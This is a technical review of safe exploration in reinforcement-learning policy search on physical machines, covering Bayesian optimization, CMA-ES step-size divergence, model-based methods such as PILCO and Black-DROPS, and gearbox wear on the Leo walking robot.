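# Safe exploration in policy search on real systems

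## How policy search puts untested settings on a real machine

Policy search is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn by trial and error. A policy is the rule that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands, and a list of numbers, the parameters θ, determines what the rule does. Policy search changes those numbers directly, runs the machine, and keeps the changes that raise its score. Engineers have used it to tune walking gaits, robot arms, quadrotors and factory drives, often because nobody has a model of the machine accurate enough to calculate the best settings. Safe exploration is the problem of running this search without breaking the machine or hurting anyone nearby.

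In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) call the learning procedure inherently unsafe because a robot cannot predict what its exploratory actions will do. Their robots learn to reach and grasp, so they worry about collisions.

### One loop on a cart and pole

The usual small example is a cart that runs along a rail and carries a pole on a hinge. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial and review, describes a complete search on this system. The controller multiplies the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed of each by its own gain, then adds the results to get the motor command. The search tunes one of the four gains and holds the other three fixed, so θ is a single number between −10 and −2.

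A trial is one complete run with one setting of θ, here 30 seconds long. The cart's target position jumps three times, and the cart has to follow it while keeping the pole up. A formula turns the recorded motion into one number, which grows with the tracking error and the motor's effort. Stenger and colleagues treat that number as a cost and minimize it. Flipping the sign turns it into a return, a score where higher is better, and the rest of this account uses returns unless otherwise stated.

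From there the search goes round in a loop: choose θ, run the trial, measure the return, and use all the results so far to choose the next θ. Two trials with the same θ rarely score exactly the same, since sensors are noisy and no two starts are identical, so the target is an average. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, write τ for the full record of one trial and R(τ) for its return. The problem is then

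J(θ) = E[ R(τ) | θ ],  θ* = argmax J(θ)

where E stands for the average over many repeats and θ* is the setting with the highest average return.

Nobody can write down J for a real machine, so the search is black-box. It uses only the settings tried and the returns measured, with no equations of the system. The search can find a better setting only by trying untested ones, so every improvement starts as a trial whose outcome nobody knows. The search can require many such trials. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues cite a ball-acquisition policy with only four parameters that took 672 trials, and a four-legged robot with 15 parameters that took about 100 with a more sample-efficient method.

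Methods also differ in when they introduce variation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes methods that draw the parameters once, at the start of a trial, from methods that disturb the command at every time step. When a method draws the parameters only once, a bad setting controls the machine until the trial ends or something outside the learner stops it.

### Choosing the next setting

Some optimizers, including *evolution strategies*, draw the settings they try from a search distribution, a probability distribution that is usually Gaussian and so densest at its centre. *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) describes how an evolution strategy draws a batch of settings, ranks them by return, and updates the distribution's mean and covariance (its centre and shape) to favour settings like the best ones. The best-known evolution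 strategy is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which also adapts the step size σ, the distribution's overall spread.

A policy search method that draws settings from a Gaussian maximizes the average return over the whole distribution, not the return at a single point, as *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (2022) explains. Because a Gaussian is unbounded, some draws land well outside the region where earlier trials went well, and a large σ makes them common.

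Bayesian optimization (BO) uses extra computation to reduce the number of trials. It fits a surrogate model to the past trials and uses it to predict the return at untried settings. The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP), which gives a posterior mean μ(θ) and a posterior standard deviation at every setting θ. The mean is the predicted return. The standard deviation, written sd(θ) here to distinguish it from the step size, indicates how far the true return may plausibly be from that prediction.

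The predicted return and its standard deviation both depend on a kernel, a formula for how similar the returns at two settings should be. In common kernels, similarity decreases with distance, so nearby trials affect the prediction most. The standard deviation is small near a trial and grows with distance from it. In the formula that Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give, once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviation depends on the positions of the trials but not on the measured returns. It therefore measures uncertainty rather than danger, and is low even at a setting right beside a trial that ended in a crash.

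Each cart-pole trial can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with the gain on the horizontal axis, from −10 to −2, and the return on the vertical axis. The mean is a line that runs through or close to the dots, and the uncertainty is a band around the line that narrows at each dot and widens where there are none.

An acquisition function reads the line and the band and gives each setting a single number, the expected usefulness of a trial there. The next trial goes wherever that number is highest. The simplest version is the *upper confidence bound*,

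a(θ) = μ(θ) + β · sd(θ)

where β sets how much the search values uncertainty. Take some invented numbers. Trials at −4 and −5 have both returned about 60. Halfway between them the GP predicts 62 with a standard deviation of 2, and out at −10, far from any trial, it predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 15. With β = 2 the scores are 66 and 80, so the next trial goes to −10, even though the surrogate predicts a worse result there. With β = 0 it would have gone to −4.5.

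Other acquisition functions combine the same two quantities differently. *Expected improvement* averages how far a trial might beat the best result so far, and *entropy search* picks the trial that should give the most information about where the optimum is.

Something similar happened in the worked example by Stenger and colleagues, which uses a method related to entropy search. After three random trials, the GP surrogate predicted good returns near the lower end of the range, but its predictions there were very uncertain. The next trial was at θ = −10, the edge of the range the engineers had allowed. The search then returned to the better region, and by its tenth step the GP predicted the optimum accurately.

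### Two routes to a dangerous trial

That trial at −10 is a mild case of exploring too far from anything tried before. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (2020) describes this as a general tendency of standard BO, in which the user sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Early in the search, the optimizer over-explores the edges of the box these limits define, producing poor trials that may damage the system and reveal little about where the optimum lies. It chooses points near the edges because they are far from the data, where the band is widest. More parameters make this worse. With ten of them, about nine-tenths of the box's volume lies within a tenth of its width from some face. An evolution strategy has no surrogate, but it can also explore too far if its step size is too large.

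The other route is to exploit the surrogate's errors. The search chooses a setting because the model wrongly predicts a high return there, not because the setting is unknown. This happens more often than the model's average error would suggest, because a surrogate overestimates the return at some settings and underestimates it at others, and picking the highest prediction tends to select an overestimate. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for finding a good design from a fixed set of past results, calls this *objective hacking*.

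Even if a model is accurate on average, optimizing with it may not find a good setting. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects several proofs of this. One concerns a class of functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average, and an optimizer that could evaluate them freely would find the minimum quickly. But no method limited to a feasible number of random samples can guarantee a result within about 0.5 of the true minimum, because the samples almost never reveal the few features that determine where each function's minimum lies.

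These proofs apply to a fixed set of data. Policy search on a machine can correct the surrogate with new trials, but to correct an over-optimistic prediction, the machine has to run the settings that the surrogate overrated.

Lowering β in the formula above makes the search explore unknown regions less. It doesn't protect against wrong predictions, because even at β = 0 the search follows the predicted mean. Staying close to settings already tried reduces both problems, but the search may miss better settings further away. Kim and colleagues note a matching split in the field between methods that can run new trials, which seek out uncertain regions to learn from them, and methods confined to old data, which often avoid those regions.

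The choice of prior also matters, because far from any data a GP's mean returns to the value the engineers assumed before the first trial. In *Virtual vs. Real*, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) set that value to the penalty for an unstable controller, so every untried region counted as unstable until data showed otherwise. This seems a sensible default for hardware. In Stenger and colleagues' review, only three of 110 hardware studies reported a prior mean other than zero or a constant.

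### What a failed trial costs

A setting that throws the cart off balance leads only to a bad score and a restart in a simulator, but on hardware it puts physical forces on the machine's parts. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, note that a robot arm using too much torque can break the object it is handling, break something nearby, or damage itself. Damage can also build up slowly. *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped* (2017) warns that testing many unstable gaits on a two-legged robot with point feet could eventually wear out or break the hardware, even if someone catches the robot before it hits the ground.

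Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues compared policy search with and without a simulator on a real cart-pole. A trial took 30 seconds on the hardware and about one second in simulation. Whenever a candidate controller broke the limits on the cart's motion or the motor's input, the system gave it a fixed penalty and returned control to a weak but stable backup controller. Their version of Bayesian optimization chose between the simulator and the hardware for each trial. It began with simulations, which mapped out the unstable regions before the real cart moved. Over ten runs, it needed an average of 2.7 hardware trials and 11.9 simulations, and it found a stabilizing controller every time. Bayesian optimization on hardware alone used an average of 3.5 trials and found no stabilizing controller in four of ten runs.

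Simulation does not remove the problem, because the chosen setting still has to be run on the real machine. In that experiment, the simulated costs were systematically lower than the real ones, so the simulator made controllers look better than they were. Where a simulator is wrong, a search can choose settings that perform well only in simulation.

Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, had a real seven-jointed robot arm balance a pole in two-minute trials. In one search, they used a pole twice as long as the one in their model, and the first controller was unstable. The search tuned four parameters over 50 trials and ended with a good controller, but unstable ones turned up throughout because a global search tends to cover the whole range of settings. The experimenters stopped a trial whenever the arm exceeded its acceleration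 or position limits.

They regarded these failures as acceptable because, in what they call a "prototyping" setting, only the final design matters and a failed trial is still informative. They contrast this with a walking robot that must improve its gait while it walks, without falling.

A failed trial can also harm the search itself. When an experiment stops early, there may be no meaningful return to record. Recording a fixed penalty instead can create a sudden jump in data that the common kernels model as smooth. Stenger and colleagues warn that designing a score that stays smooth at the border between completed and failed trials may take considerable expertise.

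### A safe result and a safe search

Suppose that s(θ) is a measured quantity, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial, and that a trial is safe when s(θ) ≥ h for some limit h. An engineer might require s(θ*) ≥ h only for the final setting θ*, allowing violations during the search, or require s(θ) ≥ h for every setting the machine runs. Stenger and colleagues call the first problem *constrained* BO and the second *safe* BO. Safe BO usually needs at least one setting known to be safe before it starts.

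It is easy to mistake safety after learning for safety during learning. A common way to teach a robot to respect a limit is to subtract a penalty from its return each time it crosses the limit, and to increase the penalty as learning goes on. Held and colleagues point out that this guarantees safety only once the policy has stopped changing, whereas any unsafe action during learning can do harm on a real robot. Keeping the robot in an isolated area while it learns reduces the possible harm. But the place where it will work may be different, and if the robot has to readjust there, it runs the risk again.

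Their own proposal is to limit the expected damage at each step of learning. They assume that the worst damage grows in proportion to the torque limit T, and require

p · T ≤ D

where p is the probability that the robot violates its safety constraint and D is the damage the engineers will tolerate. If the robot might violate the constraint every time, T can be no higher than D (in suitable units). Once the estimated probability falls to one in ten, the limit can be ten times as high. The robot starts out weak and gains strength as its record improves, with an allowance for the chance that the next update makes the policy worse. This bounds damage on average, which is less than a promise about each single trial, and the proportionality is an assumption that they did not test.

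Measurements also show the difference between the two kinds of safety. *SCAPE* (2021) studies robots that learn to handle objects that break under too much force. It notes that earlier work usually leaves exploration out of its safety assessment, and it counts violations during training. Policies that controlled only position pressed harder than the object could bear almost half the time, in either the early or the late phase of learning. The study's own method, which also learns how stiff the arm should be, was consistently safe during training.

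Most work on hardware has not required every trial to be safe. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization (BO) to tune controllers directly on physical machines, and found that 57 used plain BO and 16 used safe exploration. Leaving out safe exploration is not necessarily careless, because some machines can be stopped safely during a bad trial. An operator can stop a cart-pole halfway through and lose only the data, whereas cutting a quadrotor's motors in flight makes it crash.

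## A benchmark where large steps and a trusted surrogate made the search diverge

A search can step too far, or trust its surrogate too much, even on a mathematical function where nothing can break. *Empirical Evaluation of Contextual Policy Search with a Comparison-based Surrogate Model* (Fabisch, 2018) reports results for both cautious and aggressive settings on six such functions. The paper was about whether a surrogate would save trials when a robot has to learn several variants of one task, not about safety. The surrogate usually saved trials with cautious settings, but with aggressive settings the search diverged on five of the six functions, moving further and further from the optimum.

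The study's results are best read as a record of how one design failed in 2018, because work on this family of optimizers has continued, for example in *Warm Starting of CMA-ES for Contextual Optimization Problems* (2025).

### How CMA-ES sets the length of its steps

In each round CMA-ES draws its batch of settings by the formula

θ = m + σy,  y ~ N(0, C)

where m is the centre of the search distribution and y is a random draw from a Gaussian centred on zero, whose shape the covariance matrix C determines. If C is the identity matrix, the spread is equal in all directions and σ is simply the standard deviation of every parameter. The next m is a weighted average of the better half of the batch, in which the best setting counts most.

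CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the returns, so rescaling them in any way that keeps their order leaves the search unchanged. Hansen (2016) lists this among the method's strengths in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. On a real machine it is also a drawback, because a trial that wrecks the gearbox has the same effect on the next batch as one that narrowly comes last.

The step size follows a separate rule, based on the *evolution path*. This is a running sum of the centre's recent moves, measured in units of the distribution's own spread, in which older moves gradually fade. If p is the path, the update is

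σ ← σ · exp[ (c/d) · (‖p‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1) ]

The denominator is the path's expected length if the ranking were random, and the constants c and d control how quickly σ changes. σ shrinks when recent moves cancel out, which makes the path short. It grows when they point the same way and the path is long, because fewer, longer steps could have covered the same distance.

With Hansen's default constants for 20 parameters, a path twice the expected length raises σ by about 18% in one round. Ten such rounds multiply it by five. Even a path of length zero cuts σ by only about 15% per round.

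Nothing in the rule caps σ. In *Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on Linear Functions*, Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2012) found that on an endless slope σ diverges geometrically fast in most cases. That is sensible there, because going further always helps. But the return of a real machine can look like a slope over the region tried so far, with each faster gait scoring better than the last, and then drop sharply where the robot falls. Hansen recommends stopping the search if its spread has grown more than ten-thousand-fold, which usually means that it is diverging or started with far too small a σ. This saves computing time, but it would come much too late to protect a robot.

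The usual initial σ is also large. Hansen suggests 0.3 times the width of the interval in which the engineer expects the optimum. If the search starts in the middle, each parameter has about a 10% chance of landing outside its interval, so with 20 parameters about 87% of draws have at least one outside. The advice is meant to make the search cover a range. An engineer who knows only one safe setting has a different problem, and a later section describes a method for it that sets σ from known safe settings.

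### The same step size with more parameters

Suppose, as an invented example, that every setting within distance 2 of the centre is safe and every setting beyond it is dangerous. Let σ = 1, with equal spread in all directions. The squared distance of a draw from the centre is the sum of n squared standard normal numbers, one for each parameter, so the share of safe draws is

P(safe) = P(χ²ₙ ≤ 4)

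where χ²ₙ stands for that sum. With two parameters the share is about 86%. With 20 parameters it is about 0.005%, or one draw in 21,500.

In the larger problem, each parameter still differs from its central value by about 1, but these deviations add up. The average distance of a draw from the center grows roughly with the square root of n, from about 1.25 with two parameters to about 4.4 with 20. With 20 parameters, a batch of 50 draws would almost always contain no safe setting. For 86% of draws to be safe again, σ would have to fall to about 0.38.

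Real safe regions are rarely round. Some controller parameters hardly matter, and the machine may tolerate large changes in them, so the true share could be much higher than in this example. Even so, an engineer who finds a σ harmless when tuning two gains learns little about its effect when tuning 20. Fabisch's test functions have 20 parameters, and the search starts with σ = 1 on most of them.

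### A surrogate that learns only the order

A robot that throws a ball at a target needs different parameters for each target. The target's position is the *context*, which the learner observes before a trial but usually cannot choose. Contextual CMA-ES, the method that Fabisch extended, replaces the single centre m with a simple formula that gives a centre for each context. Returns from different contexts are hard to compare because some targets are harder to hit than others. The algorithm therefore estimates the typical return in each context, subtracts it, and ranks the trials by the remainder.

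Since CMA-ES uses only the order of the trials, a surrogate for it needs to predict only their order. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag built such a surrogate for ordinary CMA-ES in 2010 and called the combination ACM-ES. It is a *ranking support vector machine*, a function g fitted to past trials sorted from best to worst. The fit aims for

g(θᵢ) − g(θᵢ₊₁) ≥ 1

for every pair of neighbours in the list, so that each trial scores clearly above the next one, and it pays a penalty wherever it falls short. Fabisch also tried a surrogate that predicted the return itself, and the results were not promising.

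The surrogate is local. It trains only on the most recent trials, about 690 for 20 parameters. Its input for each trial is the position relative to the current centre, in units of the current spread.

ACM-ES gave its surrogate a limited role. It drew a large set of candidates and used the surrogate to make the promising ones more likely to get a real evaluation. Surrogate errors could waste evaluations, but the real scores corrected them. Fabisch found that this screening often made the contextual search converge too early. The new version, C-ACM-ES, therefore draws extra candidates, ranks them with the surrogate, and uses them directly in the update. As a result, candidates that have never had a real evaluation help to move the centre and, through the evolution path, to set σ.

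Two numbers control how heavily the search relies on the surrogate. The first is the total number of samples in each update, which combines 50 real trials with samples ranked by the surrogate. The cautious version uses 150 samples, two thirds of them from the surrogate, while the aggressive version uses 500, nine tenths of them from the surrogate. The second is the number of real trials the search collects before it first uses the surrogate, which is 3,000 in the cautious version and 100 in the aggressive one. A hundred trials is only two batches, which is very little data for learning an ordering over 20 parameters and a context.

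### Results on six functions

Fabisch took six standard test functions for optimizers and made the position of each minimum depend on the context. The sphere function is a plain bowl. The Rosenbrock function forces a search to change direction several times, and the Ackley function has many local minima. The ellipsoidal, discus and different powers functions test whether an optimizer can cope with badly scaled or irregular shapes.

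Fabisch maximized the negative of each function, so the best possible return is zero. The table shows how far below zero the average return was at the end, over 20 runs. The average covers every setting in a batch, not only the best one, which suits a question about safety because each one would have run on hardware.

| Function | Updates | No surrogate | Cautious surrogate | Aggressive surrogate |
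|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere (two context variables) | 200 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rosenbrock | 850 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ackley | 1,100 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | numerical failure |
| Ellipsoidal | 800 | 2.3 × 10² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Different powers | 600 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁷⁴ |
| Discus | 850 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 8.3 × 10²⁷ |

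On the Rosenbrock function, the cautious version ended within about 10⁻⁹ of the optimal return, while the aggressive version ended about 10¹⁵ away from it. For the aggressive version, some parameters must have reached a size of roughly a thousand or more, although the search began with draws of around 1. On the Ackley function, the program stopped producing valid numbers. The failure could not appear as a huge return there because the function levels off at a little over 22.

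These averages do not show how many of the 20 runs diverged. A single run at 3 × 10¹⁶ would be enough to produce the Rosenbrock figure. This is a weakness in the benchmark's reporting, but even one failure in 20 runs would be bad enough for someone with only one robot.

Fabisch also varied the settings one at a time and found that the two kinds of trust caused trouble on different functions. On Rosenbrock, the problem was too large a share of model-ranked samples. With the surrogate switched on after only 100 trials, the search still came within about 10⁻⁹ of the optimum when each update used two or three times the number of real samples. At five times, it ended 4 × 10⁻³ away, slightly worse than with no surrogate, and at ten times it diverged. On Ackley, switching the surrogate on early hurt the search even at the cautious share. The search ended 14 away from the optimum when it started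 using the surrogate after 100 trials, and about 1 away when it waited for 1,000. The surrogate helped only when it was switched on after 3,000 trials.

The quality of the surrogate mattered as well as how heavily the search relied on it. With the same share of model-ranked samples, using ten times more computation to fit the surrogate lowered the Rosenbrock result from about 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻¹⁴. But weighting mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily during fitting, the default in the original ACM-ES, made the Rosenbrock search diverge to about 10⁴¹. This weighting made almost no difference on the other functions, so testing the default on any of them would not have revealed the problem.

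The update rule suggests how the search can diverge, although this is a reconstruction that the experiments did not measure. If the surrogate wrongly ranks settings on one side of the centre as better, that error affects nine tenths of the evidence in each update. The centre moves to that side round after round, and because these moves point in a similar direction, the path-length rule increases the step size σ. The real trials then land further out, where the surrogate has little data, and they are too few to outweigh the samples it ranks.

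### When aggressive use paid off

On the sphere function with two context variables, the aggressive version performed best. After 200 updates, it was about 1,400 times closer to the optimal return than the search without a surrogate, while the cautious version was about 35 times further from the optimum than the search without a surrogate. Fabisch concluded that, to compete on this function, the search has to exploit the surrogate as early and as hard as possible. The surrogate can presumably learn to rank samples correctly on a simple bowl-shaped function from few trials, so waiting for 3,000 trials wastes much of a 10,000-trial run.

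However, the win depended on how the method updated its distribution. Fabisch also tested a variant of every method that uses the worst trials of each batch to narrow the distribution in their directions. With this change, the aggressive version ended 0.15 from the optimum on the same function, about ten million times further than without it.

The surrogate also gave a slight advantage early in learning in a simulated throwing task. A six-joint robot arm had to hit three targets on the ground, starting from a throw that hit a different one. The return decreased with the ball's distance from the target and with the highest speed any joint reached. Fabisch used batches of 10 and switched the surrogate on after 40 trials. These small numbers were enough because the search covered only three fixed targets instead of a continuous range. In the other simulated task, a movement had to pass through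 two points at set times, one of which changed with the context. There the surrogate's advantage appeared only after about 8,000 trials.

Fabisch acknowledged that a practical method for robots should learn within 100 to 1,000 trials, and that the surrogate began to help just after that range. The Rosenbrock comparison used 42,500 real evaluations. At 30 seconds each, the length of the cart-pole trials in the previous section, these would take about two weeks of continuous running. The cautious version does not use its surrogate until trial 3,000. An engineer who wants the surrogate to help within 1,000 trials therefore has to start it early, as the aggressive version does, and accept a higher risk of the failures in the table.

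The comparison also included C-REPS, which uses a bound ε to limit how far the search distribution may move in one update. On the discus function, it was ahead of every version of contextual CMA-ES by orders of magnitude for the first 500 trials, then stopped improving. Fabisch set ε to 1, a high value that keeps the search from settling too early, and remarked that in more realistic settings such a large ε, or a large initial step size in CMA-ES, "could result in dangerous exploration". Fabisch did not test this on a robot. Every experiment ran on a formula or in a simulator, and none counted unsafe trials. The results show that the search can diverge and under which settings, but the damage this would do to a machine depends on the limits built into it.

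### The same error in a model of the machine's motion

Fabisch's surrogate judges a setting θ directly. Many policy search methods instead learn how the machine moves. They fit a *dynamics model*

x̂ₜ₊₁ = f̂(xₜ, uₜ)

which predicts the next state of the machine, such as its positions and speeds, from the current state and the command. By applying the model again and again, the learner can simulate a whole trial on a computer. It can try thousands of policies this way and run only the best one on the machine, which is why these methods need so few real trials.

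An optimizer can exploit mistakes in this model just as it exploits a surrogate's. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a cart near the end of its rail can turn around without losing speed. A policy that drives the cart there will look excellent in the model, and a thorough search is likely to find it, but on the real rail the cart will hit the end stop.

Small errors also accumulate, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. A model that overestimates speed by 2% at every step would be wrong by a factor of 2.2 after 40 steps, the length of a four-second trial with ten commands a second. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, explain that these chains often leave the region covered by the data. Outside that region the predictions are essentially arbitrary, but a model that outputs only a single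 value still makes them "with full confidence".

The PILCO method uses a Gaussian process as the dynamics model, so each prediction comes with an uncertainty. PILCO starts with random commands, fits the model, and predicts a spread of possible states for every time step of a trial. It then adjusts the policy to improve the expected result over that spread, runs the new policy on the machine, adds the data to the model, and repeats.

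An invented example shows why the averaging helps. Three dynamics models fit the data about equally well. Policy A would score 90 under the first, 20 under the second and 10 under the third, and policy B would score 60, 55 and 50. A learner that used only the first model would choose A. A learner that averaged over all three would choose B, because B averages 55 and A averages 40. A Gaussian process averages over infinitely many models in the same way. In their survey, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe searching under an uncertain model as equivalent to looking for a robust policy, one that works under many possible dynamics.

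Deisenroth and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart-pole, where the controller first had to swing the pole up. PILCO succeeded in 94.52% of test runs. An approximation that needed less computation but tended to underestimate the model's uncertainty succeeded in about 83%. When they discarded the uncertainty and used only the model's mean prediction, PILCO never succeeded. They explain that the predicted trials ended far from the target, where small changes to the policy did not change the predicted score, so the optimizer had no direction in which to improve. Because they don't attribute the failure to the optimizer exploiting model errors, the result is weaker evidence against trusting a single model than it seems.

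Black-DROPS is a useful second test because it does not need a direction of improvement. Chatzilygeroudis, Rama and colleagues (2017) ran CMA-ES on the learned model in *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics*. To score a policy, Black-DROPS simulates a trial, drawing each next state at random from the Gaussian process's prediction. Simulated trials of the same policy therefore differ, most of all where the model is uncertain. CMA-ES compares many similar policies and averages the best, which largely evens out this noise. When the noise disturbs the ranking too much, it increases the step size σ. A large step is harmless at this stage because the samples run on a computer and only the final choice goes to the robot.

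Here leaving out the uncertainty did only modest harm, much less than with PILCO. On a simulated pendulum it made no difference, probably because one or two trials were enough to model such a simple system almost perfectly. On the simulated cart-pole, success over 120 runs fell from 93% to 90% with one type of policy and from 91% to 85% with another. On a physical arm with four joints, Black-DROPS found a working policy within five trials, compared with about six without the uncertainty, and reached high-quality controllers after six trials instead of eight or nine. Together, the two studies suggest that PILCO's gradient-based optimizer contributed a lot to its total failure without uncertainty.

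Both methods have learned quickly on real machines. PILCO learned to swing up a physical cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience and taught a robot arm costing about $370 to stack foam blocks with roughly 50 seconds per block. *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics* describes a later version of Black-DROPS that started from an adjustable simulator, with which a physical six-legged robot learned new gaits in 16 to 30 seconds. Fewer trials mean fewer chances to break something, but neither method limits how bad a single trial can be.

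Averaging can even favour risk. PILCO's usual cost, where lower is better, levels off at 1 far from the target, so uncertainty can barely raise the expected cost of a policy that is already failing, but it can lower it. For example, if the model expects a cart to end up one metre from its target and the cost is 0.25 metres wide, the expected cost is 0.999 when the prediction is accurate to about 10 centimetres. It falls to 0.85 when the prediction is uncertain by a metre, because the cart might reach the target by luck. The optimizer therefore selects the uncertain policy. Near the target, it selects the more certain one. Deisenroth and colleagues present this as a natural way to explore. That is true for learning, but it sends the machine into poorly known states early on, when the model is at its worst.

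Engineers can make PILCO avoid danger by adding a penalty for it to the cost. In earlier work with the block-stacking arm, the cost penalized collisions with obstacles. The policy kept well clear of the obstacles while the model was still uncertain, and the arm never hit one, even during training. This protection depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate. PILCO treats the model's uncertainty as independent noise at each time step, which can underestimate the total uncertainty. If the model has the friction wrong, its errors go in the same direction at every step and don't cancel as independent noise would.

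The model also cannot help until there is data to train it, so both methods collect their first data with random commands. PILCO needed about 20 trials to learn to ride a simulated unicycle, and in the first five, which used random commands, the unicycle quickly fell over.

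## A walking robot worn out by its own exploration, and limits placed beneath the learner

Leo is a two-legged robot that engineers at Delft University of Technology built to learn walking by trial and error. Foam pads soften its falls, elastic couplings shield the gears in its hips and knees from shocks, and a boom keeps it from tipping sideways. Leo could walk for more than eight hours without a breakdown when it used a preprogrammed controller, but it broke down after about five minutes on average when it learned from scratch.

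*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) attributes the five-minute figure to large and rapidly changing motor torques. It cites Meijdam's master's thesis, *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (2013), which takes the figure from an earlier doctoral thesis on Leo. Meijdam also tested gearboxes directly, and the results only partly support the torque explanation.

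### How a change of command wears a gear

Leo's learner sets the voltages of three motors thirty times a second, choosing each from seven evenly spaced values between −10.7 and +10.7 volts. It estimates the reward each choice will bring in each situation, and usually takes the choice with the highest estimate. The estimates start too high, which encourages exploration. Each time Leo tries a voltage, the estimate for that voltage drops and another looks best, so early in learning the commands jump about almost at random.

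A motor that receives random voltages from this set changes direction about 13 times a second, while a leg that swings forward and back once a second needs only two changes.

Each change of direction matters because there is a small gap between the gear teeth, known as backlash. When the torque reverses, the motor turns freely across the gap, about half a degree in Leo, and the teeth strike each other on the other side. Meijdam calculated the peak torque on the last gear as

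T_peak = T + √(T² + 2Tbk)

where T is the motor's torque, b is the size of the gap and k is the stiffness of the elastic coupling. With the values for Leo's hip, the peak at full voltage is about 2.4 times the motor's own torque. The robot does not have to fall, or even move far, for this to happen.

The gear is made of aluminium, which weakens a little with every strike. The number of strikes N that it can survive falls steeply as the torque rises, and doubling the peak torque divides N by about 14. By this formula, a reversal at full voltage uses up about 31 times as much of the gear's life as one at a third of full voltage. Meijdam added up the damage from all reversals,

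J = Σ 1 / (45 Nᵢ)

on the assumption that the gear's 45 teeth share the wear equally, and predicted a failure when J reaches 1.

Meijdam then tested how long real gearboxes of Leo's type lasted. Each motor swung a weight with about the same inertia as Leo's leg. With random voltages, three gearboxes failed after 3.1 to 3.7 hours. When each voltage could differ from the last by no more than a third of the maximum, two gearboxes had not failed after 17 hours.

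Smaller changes therefore protect real gears. But random commands took hours to break a gearbox, even under harsher conditions than in Leo's hip, whereas Leo broke down within minutes. Meijdam concluded that random motions contributed little to the five-minute figure. Falls and footsteps may have mattered more, or the test may not have reproduced the conditions of learning. Ordinary footsteps cannot fully explain the breakdowns, since Leo walked for eight hours under its preprogrammed controller. Falls are a more likely cause, because Leo needed about 5,000 falls to learn a stable gait. Learning wore Leo out, but nobody has established how much of the damage came from rapid torque changes.

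### Nine ways to choose the next command

Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing commands, with 50 learning runs for each. They used a simulator because the tests would have repeatedly damaged the real robot. They measured wear with J, which can be read as the number of gears the robot would have used up, and counted falls separately because J doesn't include them.

The *greedy* method always takes the voltage with the highest estimate. The common *ε-greedy* method does the same but picks a random voltage 5% of the time. Under PADA (previous action-dependent action), which Meijdam developed, each motor can only keep its last voltage or move one level up or down, so going from full forward to full reverse takes six steps. PADA-2 allows two levels. The OU method, named after the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, adds a slowly drifting disturbance to the greedy method's voltage,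 and OU-PADA combines this with PADA's restriction.

| Method | Gears used up | Minutes to first predicted failure | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 | 4.4 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | 79.1 | 4.4 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| PADA | 1.9 | 339 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | 4.9 | 73 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU | 58.3 | 5.2 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| OU-PADA | 2.9 | 378 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Removing the deliberate random actions did not delay the first failure. Both the greedy method and ε-greedy reached it after 4.4 minutes, presumably because the voltage an untrained learner rates best keeps changing anyway. Restricting the size of each voltage change helped far more. PADA, which does this, used up about two gears, compared with 79 for ε-greedy.

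But PADA also fell more often than ε-greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a fall can require a sudden reversal, which PADA does not allow. The results for PADA-2 fit this explanation, since its looser restriction led to fewer falls and more wear. Meijdam's smaller simulation had found no significant difference in falls.

No method was best at limiting both falls and gear wear. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA or one of its variants for a robot like Leo, which has soft aluminium gears and a body that can withstand falls. For a robot that also withstands falls but has hardened steel gears, they recommend OU or OU-PADA, which earned the highest returns. They advise against using ε-greedy on any real robot. A version of ε-greedy that replaced random voltages with drifting noise had about 40% fewer falls, with similar wear and return.

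Even after exploration ended, the gait learned with ε-greedy would have broken a gear in about 12 minutes because it kept switching the voltage rapidly. The gait learned with PADA would have run for more than 11 hours before breaking one. The reward favoured fast, energy-efficient walking and did not penalize gear wear directly.

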